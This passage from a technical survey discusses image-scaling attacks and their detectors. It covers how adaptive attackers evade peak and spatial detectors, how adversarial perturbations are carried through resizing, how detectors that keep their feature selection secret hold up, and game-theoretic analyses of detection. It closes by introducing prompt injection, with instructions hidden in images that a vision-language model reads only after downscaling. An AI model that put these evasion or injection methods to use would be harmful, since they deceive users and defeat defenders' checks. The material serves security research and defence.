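| Trigger, peaks damped to a fifth | Peak spectrum | 48.5% | 23% | 77.4% |
| Whole picture, weakest decoys tested | Peak distance | 61.9% | 43% | 99.3% |
| Trigger, weakest decoys tested | Peak distance | 33.0% | almost none | 82.7% |

For whole pictures, an altered attack succeeds if VGG-19's top five labels for it overlap with those for the original attack. For triggers, it succeeds if the backdoored model ranks the attacker's class in its top five.

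Damping costs the attacker something when the target is a whole picture, because the peaks carry much of the hidden picture. Suppose that the target is evenly 80 grey levels brighter than the source, at a ratio of 4. The attack then has 16 equal peaks. Damping the 15 outer ones to a fifth reduces the change at the pixels the scaler reads from 80 levels to

$$80\times\frac{1+15\times 0.2}{16} = 20$$

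and spreads a change of 4 levels over all the others. Only slow changes of brightness suffer like this, since the windows cover just the middle of each copy of the spectrum. Two unrelated photographs differ mostly in such slow changes. A small trigger spreads its energy over more frequencies, which may be why damping left its success rate untouched.

The altered pictures also looked worse. Damping to a fifth lowered the large picture's PSNR against its source from 23.5 to 18.0 decibels, which corresponds to a rise in typical error from 17 to 32 grey levels. The picture also lost brightness and contrast. Quiring, Müller and Rieck treat this as a limit on the attack, but it may not be a firm one. Damping removes part of what the attacker added, so by itself it should bring the picture closer to its source. The loss probably arises in converting the altered spectrum back into a picture with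 valid pixel values, and a better method might avoid some of it.

Decoys lowered attack success less, but they too reduced brightness and contrast, with a PSNR of 19.4 decibels for whole pictures. With triggers, attack success rose from 82.7% to 88.6% as the decoys got stronger. Quiring, Müller and Rieck trained a new model on each altered set of poisoned pictures, so the models may have learned to recognise the decoys along with the trigger.

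The attacker's crudest countermeasure, saving the picture as a JPEG, worked badly for whole-picture attacks. At a quality of 50, peak spectrum was still 96.1% accurate and peak distance 99.2%, while the attack's success rate had dropped to 24.3%. The countermeasure worked better for triggers. At the same quality, peak spectrum detected roughly 57% of them, and the attack still succeeded 74% of the time.

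Quiring, Müller and Rieck suggest that if damping removes all the expected peaks, a defender could invert the threshold and raise accuracy from 33.4% to 66.6%. On this mix of images, that amounts to flagging everything, including all the clean photographs. Adding a second threshold makes more sense, because a window with unusually little energy is also suspicious. The attacker would then have to damp the peaks only to an ordinary level, which is harder but still possible.

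Each attack was also tested only against the detector it was made for. Damping might leave the strongest coefficient just outside the window but close enough for peak distance to detect, and a few decoys should barely change the average that peak spectrum computes. Using both detectors could therefore force the attacker to damp and add decoys at once. Nobody seems to have measured how much doing both would reduce picture quality.

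### Do the spatial detectors hold up?

Quiring, Müller and Rieck conclude that spatial detectors withstand adaptive attackers "by design". They base this on two arguments, one for rescaling and one for the clean filter, and did not attack the detectors to test it.

They argue that an attacker cannot evade the rescaling check, which shrinks an image and then enlarges it again. Shrinking skips pixels, but enlarging uses each pixel several times, and they checked that this holds in OpenCV, Pillow and TensorFlow. If an image of a sheep shrinks to a wolf, the re-enlarged image must also show the wolf, so it will differ from the original.

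This argument shows that a strong, arbitrary change to the whole picture is hard to conceal from this detector, which is the case that matters most. But the detector only compares a distance with a threshold, so an attacker who keeps the distance small will pass. This already happened in the overlay test, where rescaling with PSNR dropped from 98.5% to 60% or less against blends of 30%, although those attackers were not trying to avoid it. An adaptive attacker could blend in as much of the target as the threshold allows, or look for a source that resembles the target.

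The choice of distance also determines how much an attacker can exploit. Comparing histograms worked well in the static tests, at 98.9%. However, a histogram records how many pixels have each brightness but not where they are, and Kim and colleagues mention that an earlier adaptive attack had already defeated a histogram check. Quiring, Müller and Rieck prefer PSNR because it compares images pixel by pixel.

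For the clean filter, they rely on earlier tests of the selective median filter, which adaptive attackers could defeat only by visibly altering the picture. Those tests measured whether the attacker's label survived the repair. A detector leaves the attacked pixels in place and only checks whether the repair changed them, so an attacker can try to make that change smaller instead of getting the label through the repair. The clean filter's 93.5% on overlays suggests that attackers have little room to do this, but a direct attack on the detector is needed to find out.

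Liu and colleagues made a similar argument, that nobody could directly attack a detector built on SPAM's counts, but Bryniarski and colleagues later found a way. The argument here is stronger because it rests on how scaling programs treat pixels and not only on missing gradients, but nobody has tried to break it.

Quiring, Müller and Rieck acknowledge that the case is weaker for triggers. The patch detectors depend on how they divide the picture, and an attacker might spread a trigger over several patches. The targeted detector, for example, uses the 60th percentile, so it ignores changes that affect fewer than 40% of the relevant pixels in a patch. The researchers left the design of such triggers to others.

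### Combining the two kinds

Quiring, Müller and Rieck recommend using both kinds of detector because each is weak where the other is strong. Peak distance and the clean filter together caught every whole-picture attack when a detection by either was enough to flag a picture. The false positive rate was 0.05%, or one false alarm across all seven settings. An attacker who adds decoys must still get past the clean filter.

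Combining the detectors brings little visible gain on small triggers. Peak spectrum and the targeted patch detector together caught 86.0% of the black boxes, with 2.0% false positives. Peak spectrum alone, with its threshold loosened to 1.85% false positives, would have caught about 85%. Any benefit would have to come against adaptive attackers. If an attacker evades the peak detector, the patch detector still catches about half of the triggers on average, but far fewer under bicubic scaling, so it is not the reliable fallback that it is for whole pictures.

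The voting rule matters as much as the choice of detectors. For triggers, a majority vote among peak spectrum, peak distance and the targeted patch detector reduced false positives to 0% but caught only 69.7% of the attacks. An adaptive attacker can also defeat this vote by evading only the two peak detectors. Flagging a picture if any of the three detects an attack caught 86.5%, with a false positive rate of 3.2%, and requires the attacker to evade all three. Quiring, Müller and Rieck argue that combinations are harder to evade, but they tested the adaptive attacks only on single detectors.

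The combination is still a sensible default for defending against whole-picture attacks. For triggers, repairing or averaging the pixels before they reach the model is safer because it does not depend on recognising the attack first. Quiring, Müller and Rieck likewise present detection as an addition to prevention.

### Attacks and detectors outside this test

All of these attacks deliver a chosen picture, or a visible trigger, to the model. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) instead describes an attack on the scaler and the classifier together. The attack computes an adversarial perturbation that takes effect when the image is resized, using only the labels the model returns. Quiring, Müller and Rieck left this attack out because it depends on the model under attack, so their detection rates do not apply to it. Its changes can be much smaller than those that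 turn a sheep into a wolf, and small changes of mixed sign would leave weak peaks, as the rainbow box did.

*CAA Toward Camouflaged and Transferable Adversarial Examples* describes an attack designed to evade detectors. It combines a low-frequency perturbation that targets the classifier with a high-frequency one that disguises the image until scaling or JPEG compression activates the attack.

Defenders have moved from comparing the pixels of a picture and its shrunken version to comparing their content. ScaleGuard, a detector in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026), rejects a picture if text appears consistently in small versions of it but not in the large one. The paper's tests include an attacker with access to the detector.

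## Adversarial perturbations carried through the resizing step

A scaling attack that turns an image of a sheep into one of a wolf has to replace the whole downscaled image, and most detectors find changes that large. But if a faint adversarial perturbation is enough to fool the classifier, the attacker only has to change the full-size image so that this perturbation appears after resizing.

### The smallest change to the full-size picture

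Apart from the final rounding, a resize computes weighted sums, so a single matrix $K$ can represent it. The matrix has one row for each pixel value of the small picture and one column for each pixel value of the large one. If $\delta$ is the perturbation that the attacker wants at the model's input, the full-size change $\Delta$ must satisfy $K\Delta=\delta$. Many changes do, because $K$ has far more columns than rows. The shortest is

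$$\Delta = K^\top (KK^\top)^{-1}\,\delta$$

Any other solution equals this one plus some change $z$ that disappears in the resize, so $Kz=0$. Since $\Delta$ has the form $K^\top v$, we have $z\cdot\Delta=(Kz)\cdot v=0$. The two changes are therefore at right angles, so adding $z$ makes the total longer. Earlier attacks searched for the solution step by step, but Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) showed in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* that this formula gives it directly.

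If no two pixels in the small image share a source pixel, this reduces to the earlier formula for a single target pixel. With nearest-neighbour resizing at a scaling ratio of 4, an attacker therefore needs to change only one pixel in each block of 16, and $\Delta$ has the same length as $\delta$.

Area averaging requires all 16 pixels to change by the full value of $\delta$, so $\Delta$ is $\sqrt{16}=4$ times as long as $\delta$. OpenCV's bilinear kernel averages four of the 16 pixels at this ratio, so $\Delta$ is $\sqrt{4}=2$ times as long as $\delta$.

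An attacker who doesn't know the kernel can enlarge $\delta$ by interpolation. $\delta$ then survives resizing intact if the system uses nearest-neighbour scaling and reads the right pixels, but area averaging weakens it.

### What each version leaves behind

The table shows one row of a picture in which $\delta$ alternates between +2 and −2. The residual is each pixel's difference from the mean of its two neighbours. The lengths are for a two-dimensional picture and are expressed as multiples of $\delta$'s length.

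| Full-size change | Length | Perturbation along a row | Its high-pass residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, nearest-neighbour | 1 | 2, 0, 0, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0 | 2, −1, 0, 1, −2, 1, 0, −1 |
| Smallest, area averaging | 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2, −2, −2, −2, −2 | 2, 0, 0, 2, −2, 0, 0, −2 |
| Bilinear enlargement of $\delta$ | 1.5 to 4, longer if $\delta$ is smooth | 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0 |

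The change for nearest-neighbour scaling alters isolated pixels. The change for area averaging forms flat blocks with steps between them, like JPEG blocks of half the usual width. Interpolation leaves the weakest residual, with an abrupt change in slope at every fourth pixel. Popescu and Farid's detector looks for this kind of periodic pattern, but it is designed for pictures that themselves follow the interpolation rule. Here only a faint perturbation follows that rule, and the photograph's texture masks it.

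The Fourier peaks of a scaling attack mostly disappear too. In the earlier example of a hidden photograph at a ratio of 4, the changes added up to about 502,000 in the middle of a peak, while a typical noise coefficient was 4,500. If $\delta$ instead consists of changes of 2 grey levels with unrelated signs, its typical coefficient is $2\sqrt{50{,}176}$, or about 450. The spectrum still contains 16 copies of $\delta$'s spectrum, but each copy is flat and well below the noise.

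A defender who knows the scaler could instead compare the pixels it reads with the ones it skips. If fine noise in the photograph has a standard deviation of 5 grey levels, a perturbation of 2 levels at the pixels a nearest-neighbour scaler reads raises their variance from 25 to 29, or by 16%. With 50,176 such pixels in each colour channel, chance would shift the measured variance by only about 0.6%, so the comparison might reveal the attack. Real photographs would make this harder, because camera processing and JPEG compression leave their own patterns, which repeat every two or eight pixels.

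The targeted patch detector from the previous section also focuses on the pixels the scaler reads. But it compares patches with one another, so it would probably miss a perturbation spread evenly over the image.

### The cost of ignoring the resize

Many attackers see only the label that a service returns. A decision-based attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original image while keeping the label wrong. To find a good direction, it submits many copies with different random noise and checks which change the label.

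If the attack adds this noise to the full-size picture, much of it lands on pixels that the resize discards. Under nearest-neighbour scaling at a ratio of $r$, only $1/r^2$ of the squared length of an evenly spread change reaches the model, so the attack needs a change $r$ times as long to deliver the same amount to the model.

Measurements by Sitawarin and colleagues fit this closely. They attacked an ImageNet classifier with HopSkipJump, a widely used decision-based attack. Without a resize, the average perturbation had a length of 3.6, with brightness running from 0 to 1. When the system shrank pictures from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side by nearest-neighbour scaling, the average length rose to 16.5. It grew by a factor of 4.6, the same as the scaling ratio.

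Their remedy is to shrink the picture, run the attack at the model's input size, and use the formula to convert the result into a full-size change. This made the attack about as effective as one on the model alone. Identifying the system's preprocessing often took only a few hundred queries, and the attacker can reuse that knowledge for every later picture. The formula ignores the limits of the brightness range and the rounding to whole grey levels, so the converted picture may miss its target slightly.

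### Searching through the resize

*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, by Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, builds the resize into the search itself. Their method draws random noise $u$ at the small size, converts it to full-size noise and adds that to the large picture $X$. An exact conversion would mean solving an optimisation problem for every sample, so they take a single gradient instead:

$$\nabla_U \big\lVert K(X+U) - (KX+u)\big\rVert_2^2$$

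For a plain resize and $U=0$, this is $-2K^\top u$, which is the earlier formula without the inverse and with a different constant factor. If the scaler averages separate blocks with equal weights, both formulas give perturbations along the same line, so the shortcut is no worse. In a test on 50 face photographs, the perturbation's length was 1.72 with the shortcut and 1.68 without it.

The main test used ImageNet images of 672 by 672 pixels, which OpenCV's bilinear mode shrank to 224 by 224 for a ResNet-50 classifier. To compare images of different sizes, Gao and colleagues divided each perturbation's length by the scaling ratio. The table gives the median of this scaled length, followed by the share of images on which the attack succeeded with a scaled length of at most 1.

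| HSJ attack | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| On the small picture, no resize | 1.78 / 33% | 0.94 / 53% |
| On the large picture, ordinary noise | 1.42 / 36% | 0.82 / 60% |
| On the large picture, converted noise | 0.45 / 74% | 0.28 / 90% |
| Converted noise, against the median filter | 1.24 / 39% | 0.68 / 67% |

With converted noise, the attack succeeded more often after 10,000 queries than the small-picture attack did after 20,000. Sign-OPT, another decision-based attack, gained almost as much.

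The choice of measure explains most of this gain. On face photographs, after 10,000 queries, the scaled length was 5.26 at 224 pixels, 1.73 at 672 and 1.03 at 1,120. Multiplying the last two by their ratios of 3 and 5 gives 5.19 and 5.15, so the total change stayed almost the same. The formula predicts this for a scaler that copies one pixel per block, as OpenCV's bilinear mode does at odd whole-number ratios. The attacker benefits because the same total change is harder to see in a picture with 9 or 25 times as many pixels. At a ratio of 4, where the bilinear kernel uses four pixels per block, the scaled length should fall only by half.

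The largest change to any single pixel does not shrink, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help when that change is limited. A scaled length of 0.45 corresponds to about 0.9 grey levels at each pixel the scaler reads, so rounding could also undo part of the perturbation when the attacker saves the picture.

The method still worked when Gao and colleagues attacked a commercial service, Tencent's image-analysis service, with 100 photographs. They counted an attack as successful if it pushed the correct label's score below 10% with a perturbation whose scaled length was at most 2. With 3,000 queries per picture, at a cost of $1.18, they succeeded on 51.7% of the photographs, compared with 21.8% for the small-picture attack. Even with 1,000 queries, they succeeded on 25.9%.

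They also tried the more obvious approach of making a small adversarial image first and then hiding it with an ordinary scaling attack. On an undefended system, their joint search did better with 5,000 queries than this two-step attack with 20,000. Decision-based attacks end very close to the boundary between classes, so a slight error in hiding the small image can restore the correct label. Sitawarin and colleagues also work in two steps, but their formula avoids most of that error when the system only resizes the picture.

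### Prevention filters and detectors

The selective median filter stops ordinary scaling attacks because they need large changes. For example, a window with the values 100, 101, 103, 104, 106, 108 and 109 has a median of 104. An attacker has to change four of the seven pixels to raise the median to 200, but can raise it to 106 by changing only the 104 to 106.

The filter also slows the search, because raising the middle pixel has no further effect once it passes the next value. Gao and colleagues therefore computed gradients as if the filter took a weighted average of the middle 60% of the values. The scaled length after 10,000 queries was 6.01 without this step and 1.24 with it.

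They count the median filter among the defences they defeated, but it still gave considerable protection. After 20,000 queries, the scaled length was 0.68 with the filter and 0.28 without it. A scaler that weights all pixels equally would raise the length to roughly the small-picture result of 0.94, so the filter closed about 60% of the gap between 0.28 and that result.

The attacks failed against the version of the filter that picks a random pixel from the window. Averaged over its random choices, this filter followed by a resize weights all pixels equally, so no pixel gives the attacker an advantage. The median version had looked better in the earlier tests because it restored the original label more often. Area scaling and Pillow's bilinear mode also resisted the attacks. Even an attacker using PGD with full access to the model gained nothing from the larger image available before resizing.

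The three checks in Decamouflage did not detect the attack. When Gao and colleagues shrank and re-enlarged the pictures, the differences from the originals fell in the same range for attacked and untouched pictures. The example spectra showed no extra peaks. Gao and colleagues gave no detection rates, and suggested that a trained detector might still find the perturbation. Quiring, Müller and Rieck left out this attack, so the near-perfect scores of the peak detectors do not cover it.

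### A perturbation that resizing switches on

*CAA* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the camouflaged attack mentioned in the previous section. The attack combines a smooth perturbation with a fine-grained one that cancels the smooth one's effect until the target system shrinks the picture, compresses it as a JPEG, or does both. At full size, the picture should therefore look harmless to both a detector and a person.

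Suppose the smooth part of a perturbation adds 3 to every pixel in a row and the fine part alternates between +2 and −2. The sum is 5, 1, 5, 1, and averaging each pair leaves 3, 3, so resizing removes the fine part, which hid the attack, and keeps the smooth part, which is the attack itself.

To make the smooth part, Zou and colleagues trained a generator network on pictures resized and compressed by random amounts, so the attacker doesn't need the target's exact settings. They then adjusted the fine part over 100 rounds, each time bringing the full-size picture's features in a substitute network closer to the original's while keeping the processed picture's features adversarial. Together, the two parts could change a pixel value by up to 16 grey levels.

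After images were resized from 448 to 224 pixels and JPEG-compressed, the attack fooled robust classifiers 96.3% of the time on average. It also worked with nearest-neighbour scaling, which skips pixels instead of averaging them. However, those tests included JPEG compression, which removes fine detail by itself.

Zou and colleagues tested the camouflage in three ways:

- **Label check.** A separate classifier labelled the full-size picture, and the camouflage succeeded if the label was correct. The average success rate was about 63% with ordinary classifiers and 84% with adversarially trained ones. Without the 100 rounds of adjustment, the average over both kinds was 7.2%.
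- **Adversarial detector.** A published detector based on the classifier's predictions missed 89.2% of the pictures, about four times the rate for competing attacks.
- **Decamouflage.** Minimum and maximum filters revealed no hidden picture, and the spectrum had only one bright point. This was a comparison of example images by eye, with no detection rate.

None of these tests used a trained steganalysis detector such as ESRM or SRNet. These detectors might do better because they are designed to detect changes in high-frequency detail, and Zou and colleagues' spectra show more of this detail in the camouflaged images than in the original photographs.

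The camouflage also depends on the detector being run before the picture is resized. If the defender runs it on the processed picture that the classifier receives, most of the camouflage is gone and an ordinary low-frequency attack remains. The attack by Gao and colleagues is easier to detect in the full-size picture, because that is the only place a detector can compare the pixels the scaler uses with those it skips. A defender who expects both attacks would have to check the picture before and after resizing.

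## Detectors that keep their chosen features secret

An adaptive attacker relies on knowing what the detector measures. Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent, for example, needs the detector's gradients or those of a close copy. Keeping a whole design secret is hard, so cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume the opponent knows everything about the system except a short key. A detector can follow the same principle by using a secret key to select its features from a long public list.

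### Random feature selection

In *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018) tried this on adaptive histogram equalisation, which adjusts the contrast of each part of a picture separately, and on median filtering with windows of 3, 5 or 7 pixels a side. Neither manipulation is an adversarial attack, but the public list consisted of the 686 SPAM features, which Liu and colleagues used to detect adversarial images.

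The experiment used 2,000 photographs, shrunk by a factor of 4 and converted to greyscale. A support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, learned from 1,400 of them. With all 686 features, it made no errors on the other 600. But an attacker who knew this detector could fool it on every manipulated test photograph, with a typical change of less than half a grey level.

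The defence replaces this SVM with one trained on only $k$ randomly chosen features. The attacker knows the training pictures and the full list of features, but not which ones were chosen, and so attacks the full detector. The table shows the share of manipulated pictures that each detector missed, averaged over 100 random selections for $k=20$.

| Detector | Histogram equalisation | Median filter, 3 by 3 |
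|---|---|---|
| All 686 features, no attack | 0% | 0% |
| All 686 features, attacked | 100% | 100% |
| 20 secret features, no attack | 1.3% | 0% |
| 20 secret features, attacked | 36–55% | 29–59% |

False alarms stayed close to zero. The defender loses at most 1.3 percentage points of detection without an attack, but catches 41 to 71% of the attacked pictures instead of none.

The ranges cover three attack strengths. The weakest attack stops when the full detector's estimated probability of manipulation falls to 50%, and the strongest continues until it falls to 10%. For histogram equalisation, moving from the weakest to the strongest attack raises the typical change from 0.48 to 0.64 grey levels, which is still invisible. Secrecy makes the attacker's success uncertain, but it doesn't force visible damage to the picture. Chen, Tondi and colleagues conclude that the attacker's chance of success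 falls below 0.4, but this does not hold for the strongest attack when the detector uses 20 features.

### Why an attack on all the features can fail against a few

Suppose that two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Their averages are (2, 1) in manipulated pictures and (−2, −1) in untouched ones. The best linear detector then computes

$$2v_1 - v_2$$

and flags a picture if the result is positive. It subtracts the second feature, even though manipulation raises it, because the two features share much of their random variation and the subtraction cancels some of it.

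The shortest attack on a typical manipulated picture moves it from (2, 1) to (0.8, 1.6), where the result is zero. A detector that uses only the first feature still gets a positive value. For a detector that uses only the second, the value rises from 1 to 1.6, so the attack makes the picture look more manipulated. Doubling the attack moves the picture to (−0.4, 2.2), which fools the first single-feature detector but not the second.

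This protection makes detection less accurate. Without an attack, and assuming normally distributed features, the two-feature detector is wrong on 1.3% of pictures, compared with 2.3% for the first feature alone and 16% for the second alone.

Independent features give much less protection, because the attack pushes every feature in the direction that helps the attacker. Chen, Tondi and colleagues modelled 300 independent features. By their formula, an attack that goes 20% further than the boundary would still fool a detector with 20 secret features about 58% of the time. They found that correlated features did considerably better, especially after they divided each feature by its standard deviation.

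### Measuring position and frequency together

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2023) applied secret feature selection to adversarial images in *Towards an Accurate and Secure Detector against Adversarial Perturbations* (later retitled *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations*). They observe that photographs have fine detail in some places, such as foliage, and little in others, such as a clear sky. Most attacks spread fine noise over the whole picture. A detector can use this difference only if it measures both how fine a detail is and where it lies.

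A Fourier wave covers the whole picture, so its magnitude gives the strength of one frequency but not its location. This limits detectors such as SpectralDefense's picture-only version. A single pixel has an exact position, but changing its value adds equally to every frequency. Wang and colleagues use Krawtchouk functions as a compromise between Fourier waves and single pixels.

For a row with pixels numbered from 0 to $L$, the simplest of these functions is

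$$\bar K_0(z;P,L)=\sqrt{\binom{L}{z}P^z(1-P)^{L-z}}$$

This is the square root of the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of $z$ heads in $L$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $P$. It forms a bump around position $PL$. With $L=100$ and $P=0.25$, about 95% of its squared weight lies within 9 pixels of pixel 25.

The function of order $n$ multiplies this bump by a polynomial that crosses zero $n$ times. A higher order therefore responds to finer detail, and $P$ controls the position. For a whole picture $f$, one function, $a(x)$, runs along the rows with order $n$ and $P=P_x$. Another, $b(y)$, runs along the columns with order $m$ and $P=P_y$. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of the pixels:

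$$c=\sum_{x}\sum_{y} a(x)\,b(y)\,f(x,y)$$

The weights for a row of three pixels show the effects of the order and of $P$.

| Order | $P=0.5$ | $P=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.71, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.61, 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 0.61, −0.50, −0.61 |
| 2 | 0.50, −0.71, 0.50 | 0.25, −0.61, 0.75 |

Lowering $P$ moves the weight to the left at order 0 but to the right at order 2. In a longer row, the centre of the squared weights moves from $LP$ at the lowest order to $L(1-P)$ at the highest, and functions of intermediate order spread over most of the row. The functions combine position and frequency, but the position depends on the order as well as on $P$.

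The secret key seeds a pseudorandom number generator that selects the orders $n$ and $m$ and the positions $P_x$ and $P_y$. Wang and colleagues prefer to sample a few positions and many orders. They group coefficients of similar frequency into bands, add up the coefficients in each band, and train an SVM on the sums.

Each of these sums applies fixed weights to the pixel values, so an attacker who knew the weights could easily cancel a perturbation's effect on it. For a detector with 100 sums, the attacker would have to satisfy 100 linear conditions and would have 150,528 values to adjust in a typical ImageNet input. Nearly all the protection therefore depends on keeping the key secret.

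### Results against static attackers

On MNIST, Wang and colleagues trained the detector on one attack and tested it on others. The table gives the share of adversarial images detected. The detector wrongly flagged at most about 1.5% of untouched images.

| Trained on | Other attacks among FGSM, BIM and PGD | FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 76.9% | 77.5% |
| BIM | 100% | 84.8% | 78.8% |
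| PGD | 100% | 80.3% | 78.7% |
| FAB | 100% | – | 79.1% |
| Square | 100% | 89.1% | – |

Minimal perturbations were harder to detect, as with the Fourier detectors. Wang and colleagues also trained one detector on 15 attacks at once, using only 333 adversarial images from each. Its accuracy was close to 100% on most attacks and lowest on DeepFool, at about 87%.

On ImageNet photographs, which are a harder test than MNIST digits, the detector was about 5 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier one and about 10 points more accurate than the rest, including Liu and colleagues' steganalysis detector. Most of the earlier detectors' scores came from another paper, so small differences in set-up could affect the comparison.

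The ImageNet comparison also used universal perturbations, single patterns that each fool a classifier on many pictures. Apart from the effects of clipping and rounding, such a pattern shifts any given weighted sum by the same amount in every picture. This makes it easier to learn than a perturbation computed separately for each picture.

Universal perturbations also accounted for most of the near-perfect results when the detector was trained on one collection of face photographs and tested on another. The exception was a detector trained on Multi-PIE and tested on MEDS. It caught every adversarial image, but its precision of 91.5% implies that it also flagged about 9% of the untouched faces.

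### A security claim without an attack

According to Wang and colleagues, an attacker who knows about the detector would need a perturbation that still fools the classifier but has little energy in the coefficients the detector uses. Without the key, the attacker can't tell which coefficients to avoid, and avoiding all of them would leave no perturbation.

They report no experiment with such an attacker. They say in the abstract that numerical analysis demonstrates the detector's security as well as its accuracy, but their experiments measure only accuracy. They cite Chen, Tondi and colleagues for the principle of secret selection, but attacks in that work still succeeded 29 to 59% of the time against 20 secret features. That result supports the claim that secrecy makes attacks less reliable, but not the abstract's stronger claim that it blocks them.

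### What an attacker could learn from substitute detectors

An attacker who knows the algorithm can train detectors with other keys and look for a picture that passes them. Chen, Tondi and colleagues tested a version of this by training 50 or 100 detectors on different random selections of features and attacking the average of their outputs. This worked about as well as attacking the full detector when the task was detecting histogram equalisation, but always worse when it was detecting median filtering.

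The result is encouraging for the defender but leaves room for better attacks. The attack became more effective as the number of substitutes rose from 50 to 100, the largest number tested. It also changed the features directly, without having to produce an actual image, and was tested only against the less secure version without normalisation.

Lowering the average score may also be a poor goal for the attacker. If an attack pushes some substitutes' scores far below the threshold, the average can be low even though other substitutes still flag the picture. An attacker could instead keep lowering whichever score is currently highest until every substitute passes the picture. This would avoid the wasted perturbation that Bryniarski and colleagues describe.

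Other research suggests that hiding a detector's parameters is weak protection on its own. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated ten detectors, even when the attacker did not know the detector's exact parameters. They relied on transferability, the tendency of an attack on one model to work on another. As the two-feature example shows, a secret choice of features should hinder transfer more than secret weights on known features, but nobody seems to have measured the difference for the Krawtchouk detector.

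An attacker may not need substitutes. GINA, for example, evaded SCRMQ1 almost completely without using any detector. If an attack weakens nearly all the features on the public list, it matters little which ones the key selects. Krawtchouk functions might do better than high-pass features because their low orders respond to smooth changes, but photographs also vary most at low frequencies.

### What repeated queries could reveal

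An attacker has no hope of guessing which 20 of the 686 features the detector uses, because there are about $1.7\times10^{38}$ possible selections. But the attacker only needs a picture that passes. If three attacked pictures each had an independent 40% chance of passing, at least one would pass 78% of the time. In practice the outcomes are linked, because the detector checks all three pictures using the same features.

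Seeing the detector's decisions would help an attacker far more. Decision-based attacks such as HopSkipJump don't need to identify the features, and a fixed key keeps the decisions consistent, so the attacker can combine results from thousands of queries.

Neither study tested this. Chen, Tondi and colleagues assume that the attacker can't query the detector. That is reasonable for a forensic analyst who examines pictures in private, but less so for an online service. The service that Wang and colleagues describe refuses any picture that the detector flags, so the attacker learns the result from each refusal.

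Wang and colleagues accept that repeated queries could succeed in theory, and suggest blocking heavy users and changing the key. Blocking is less effective if the attacker spreads queries over many accounts. Changing the key makes earlier answers less useful, but the defender must then train a new SVM, because a different key produces different features. How often the defender must change the key depends on how many queries an attack needs, which has not been measured.

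### The contest as a game

Game theory can be used to calculate how much secrecy helps a detector. *How Secure Are The Adversarial Examples Themselves?* (Zeng, Deng and colleagues, 2022) models detection as a game between an attacker and an investigator. The investigator first adds noise to the picture, removes it and checks whether the classifier's label changes. If the label stays the same, the investigator applies an SRM steganalysis detector.

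Like feature squeezing and ESRM, the two steps have opposite weaknesses: the noise test tends to miss strong attacks, and steganalysis tends to miss weak ones. Suppose that the investigator could use only one step at a time, with these detection rates:

| Test | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 70% | 10% |
| Steganalysis | 20% | 80% |

If the attacker knows which test the investigator will use, the investigator can guarantee only a 20% chance of detection, by always using steganalysis. If the investigator instead chooses the test by tossing a fair coin and keeps the result secret, either attack has a 45% chance of detection, even if the attacker knows about the coin toss.

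In the actual game, the investigator divides a fixed total false positive rate between the noise test and steganalysis, and the attacker chooses the attack's strength. The payoff is the detection rate, which the investigator wants to raise and the attacker wants to lower. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

The 2022 paper assumed that the players move in turn and have complete information about each other. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Detection Bayesian Game*, removed both assumptions. They tested four attacks on a ResNet-18 classifier, using 7,000 ImageNet pictures for training and 3,000 for testing. MI is BIM with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and ST shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. With complete information, the equilibrium detection rates were:

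| Attack | Total false positive rate | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| C&W | 3% | 36% |
| ST | 3% | 85% |
| BIM | 6% | 80% |
| MI | 6% | 78% |

Against C&W, the investigator gives the whole 3% to steganalysis two thirds of the time and to the noise test one third of the time. The attacker uses a confidence $\kappa$ of 10 with probability 0.87 and 5 with probability 0.13. The equilibrium strengths are fairly low for all four attacks, with $\kappa$ at most 10 or $\epsilon$ at most 4 grey levels.

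In a second version of Zeng and colleagues' game, the attacker also hides which attack is in use. Both players know the detectors, the available attacks, the possible strategies and the payoffs, and the investigator considers the four attacks equally likely. Detection of C&W at a 3% false positive rate then falls from 36% to 20%, so secrecy helps the attacker too.

The 20% may not be a true equilibrium value. The published method averages the four payoff tables at each step of the strength scale, which assumes that every attack uses the same step. It lets each attack choose its own strength only after fixing the investigator's strategy. An investigator who planned for those separate choices could do at least as well on average across the four attacks.

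The payoffs also leave out failed attacks, because Zeng and colleagues ran the detectors only on images that had received the attacker's target label. A weak attack might avoid detection but fail more often to change the label, so an attacker who counts failures could prefer a stronger one.

More importantly, the attacker in this game can adjust only the strength of a standard attack, and cannot smooth the perturbation or follow the detector's gradients. In a zero-sum game with complete information, giving the attacker more options can never raise the equilibrium detection rate, so the investigator could guarantee no more than the 36% for C&W against a less restricted attacker.

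## Instructions that vision-language models read only in shrunken images

Most of the attacks described so far make a classifier give a wrong label. A vision-language model (VLM) takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Because it can read writing in pictures, an attacker can put instructions in one. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model processes for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a photograph.

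Text hidden in an image has to be clear enough for the model to read but faint enough for people to miss. In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), increasing the text's visibility setting from 0 to 20 raised the attack's success rate from 18% to 64%. An image-scaling attack avoids this trade-off because the user sees the full-size image and the model reads the shrunken one.

### A calendar stolen through a resized picture

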